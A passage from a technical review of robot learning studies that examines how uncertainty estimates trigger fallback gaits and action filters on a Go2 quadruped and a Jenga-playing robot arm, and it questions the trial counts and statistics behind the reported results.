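| PROOF | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

In the first version, the teacher policy was never trained to walk without its terrain latent, so the student had no blind gait to fall back on and failed every time. The second version included that training but passed its terrain estimate straight to the policy, without a variance or a gate.

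Wang and colleagues describe this second version as close to PROOF. That description fits its reward for following the commanded speed, which was only 0.03 lower on four of the five terrains, but not its success rate, which was 4 to 22 percentage points lower. Only the 4-point difference, on rough ground, is small enough to be plausibly due to chance.

Fallback training still improved success far more than the detector did. The average success rate was zero without fallback training and 85% with it, and adding the variance head and gate together raised it by another 14 points. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the variance, because the version that scored 85% lacked both parts. The gate also takes the terrain estimate and the robot's movement as inputs, so it might detect a corrupted image without the variance.

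Wang and colleagues tested the physical Go2 under six kinds of corruption, including a covered lens, a flashlight and a waving mirror. For each kind, they ran five trials at each of three commanded speeds, on both flat ground and stairs. The robot succeeded in 173 of the 180 trials, but 60 of the 180 had a commanded speed of zero and were presumably easier. All seven failures happened on stairs at 0.5 or 1 m/s, where the robot succeeded in 53 of 60 trials.

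Five of the seven failures came from artificial motion blur, which mixes each depth image with earlier ones. A blurred image can look like ordinary stairs in slightly the wrong place, whereas blocked frames and noise look nothing like stairs. The mixing weight was 0.8. If it applied to the earlier images, the blurred image lagged by four frames on average, or 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second. At 1 m/s the robot covers 40 cm in that time, more than the 30 cm depth of one stair. A gate trained on blocked frames, patches and noise may well have let such images through, much as a payload detector can miss a history that mixes two loads.

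Wang and colleagues did not report testing any other version on the robot under these corruptions, so the trials do not show how much the gate contributed. In separate trials with clean images, the robot also jumped gaps and climbed platforms, which suggests that false alarms rarely occurred just before take-off. The researchers state that the variance is a relative signal for triggering the fallback, not a calibrated measure of error in the terrain estimate, so an engineer cannot convert it into an expected error in centimetres.

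### Filters that choose among actions

Other hardware trials use uncertainty to decide which action a robot should take. Yu and colleagues repeated their obstacle test on a physical Go2, using a dynamics model trained on an hour of collision-free human driving. The robot walked at 0.5 m/s under random commands to turn left, go straight or turn right. A filter replaced any command whose uncertainty score was above a threshold, which was set so that 95% of familiar inputs fell below it. The remedy was the same training penalty as in their simulations.

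| Detector | Success, standard model | Success, with remedy | Commands replaced, standard model | Executed steps above threshold, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.24 | 0.38 | 5% | 3% |
| Flow matching | 0.90 | 1.00 | 34% | 16% |
| Ensemble | 0.15 | 0.75 | 54% | 51% |

The nearest-neighbour result is the closest in these trials to a confident error on hardware. The robot failed in 76% of its runs, but the filter replaced about 5% of the commands, the rate expected on familiar inputs. An engineer could not have seen from the detector's output that anything was wrong.

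The ensemble's disagreement, by contrast, exceeded the threshold on about half of the steps that the robot actually took, ten times the intended rate, so an alarm carried little information. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes in the scene increased the disagreement, which then grew over the imagined rollouts. Such changes also violate the exchangeability assumption that the threshold relies on.

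The remedy raised the ensemble's success rate from 0.15 to 0.75. Yu and colleagues report 50 trials, but 15% of 50 is 7.5, so the actual number is unclear. The smallest number that fits both rates is 20, with 3 successes before and 15 after. Even with 20 trials, the improvement is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The gains for the other detectors are less certain. For nearest neighbours, the increase from 12 to 19 successes in 50 trials is only about 1.5 standard errors. For flow matching, all five failures occurred with the standard model, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

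The comparison of the three detectors was uneven because the ensemble's filter looked ahead over imagined rollouts, while the other two assessed one step at a time. Yu and colleagues also give no success rate for random commands without a filter, so the table does not show whether the weaker filters helped, or by how much.

The ensemble's filter follows a method from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy's *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). They applied it to a Franka robot arm playing Jenga, which had to pull a block out of a wooden tower and place it on top. They trained a dynamics model on 720 recorded runs, of which 90 ended in failure. The filter treats a predicted state as a failure if the tower collapses or if the members of an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold. It learns from imagined rollouts to avoid these states.

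Seo and colleagues set a threshold that allows for brief spikes in disagreement. For each familiar run, they find the score that only a chosen share of its steps exceed, then apply the conformal procedure to these scores across runs. With shares of 5% of steps and 10% of runs, for example, at least 90% of new runs under familiar conditions will have alarms on no more than 5% of their steps. In a simulated driving task, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

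In their main hardware test, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each knocked the tower down. Fewer towers fell with their filter than with an earlier one that guarded against predicted collapses but ignored disagreement. In a simulated block-pulling task with 1,000 starting positions, adding disagreement to the filter reduced failures from 30% to 20% but raised unfinished attempts from 1% to 8%. GRAM's hardware trials include no comparison in which the use of uncertainty is the main difference.

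Since every replayed sequence had ended in a collapse, the replays could not measure false alarms. When a person operated the arm, the filter allowed careful tilting and pulling but intervened against erratic movements. Seo and colleagues give no false alarm rate for these sessions.

A filter like this protects the robot by steering it back towards familiar states. That suits Jenga, because the arm can try a gentler pull, but a quadruped carrying 9 kg cannot bring its payload back into the training range by walking differently. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs, which excludes payloads heavier than those in training.
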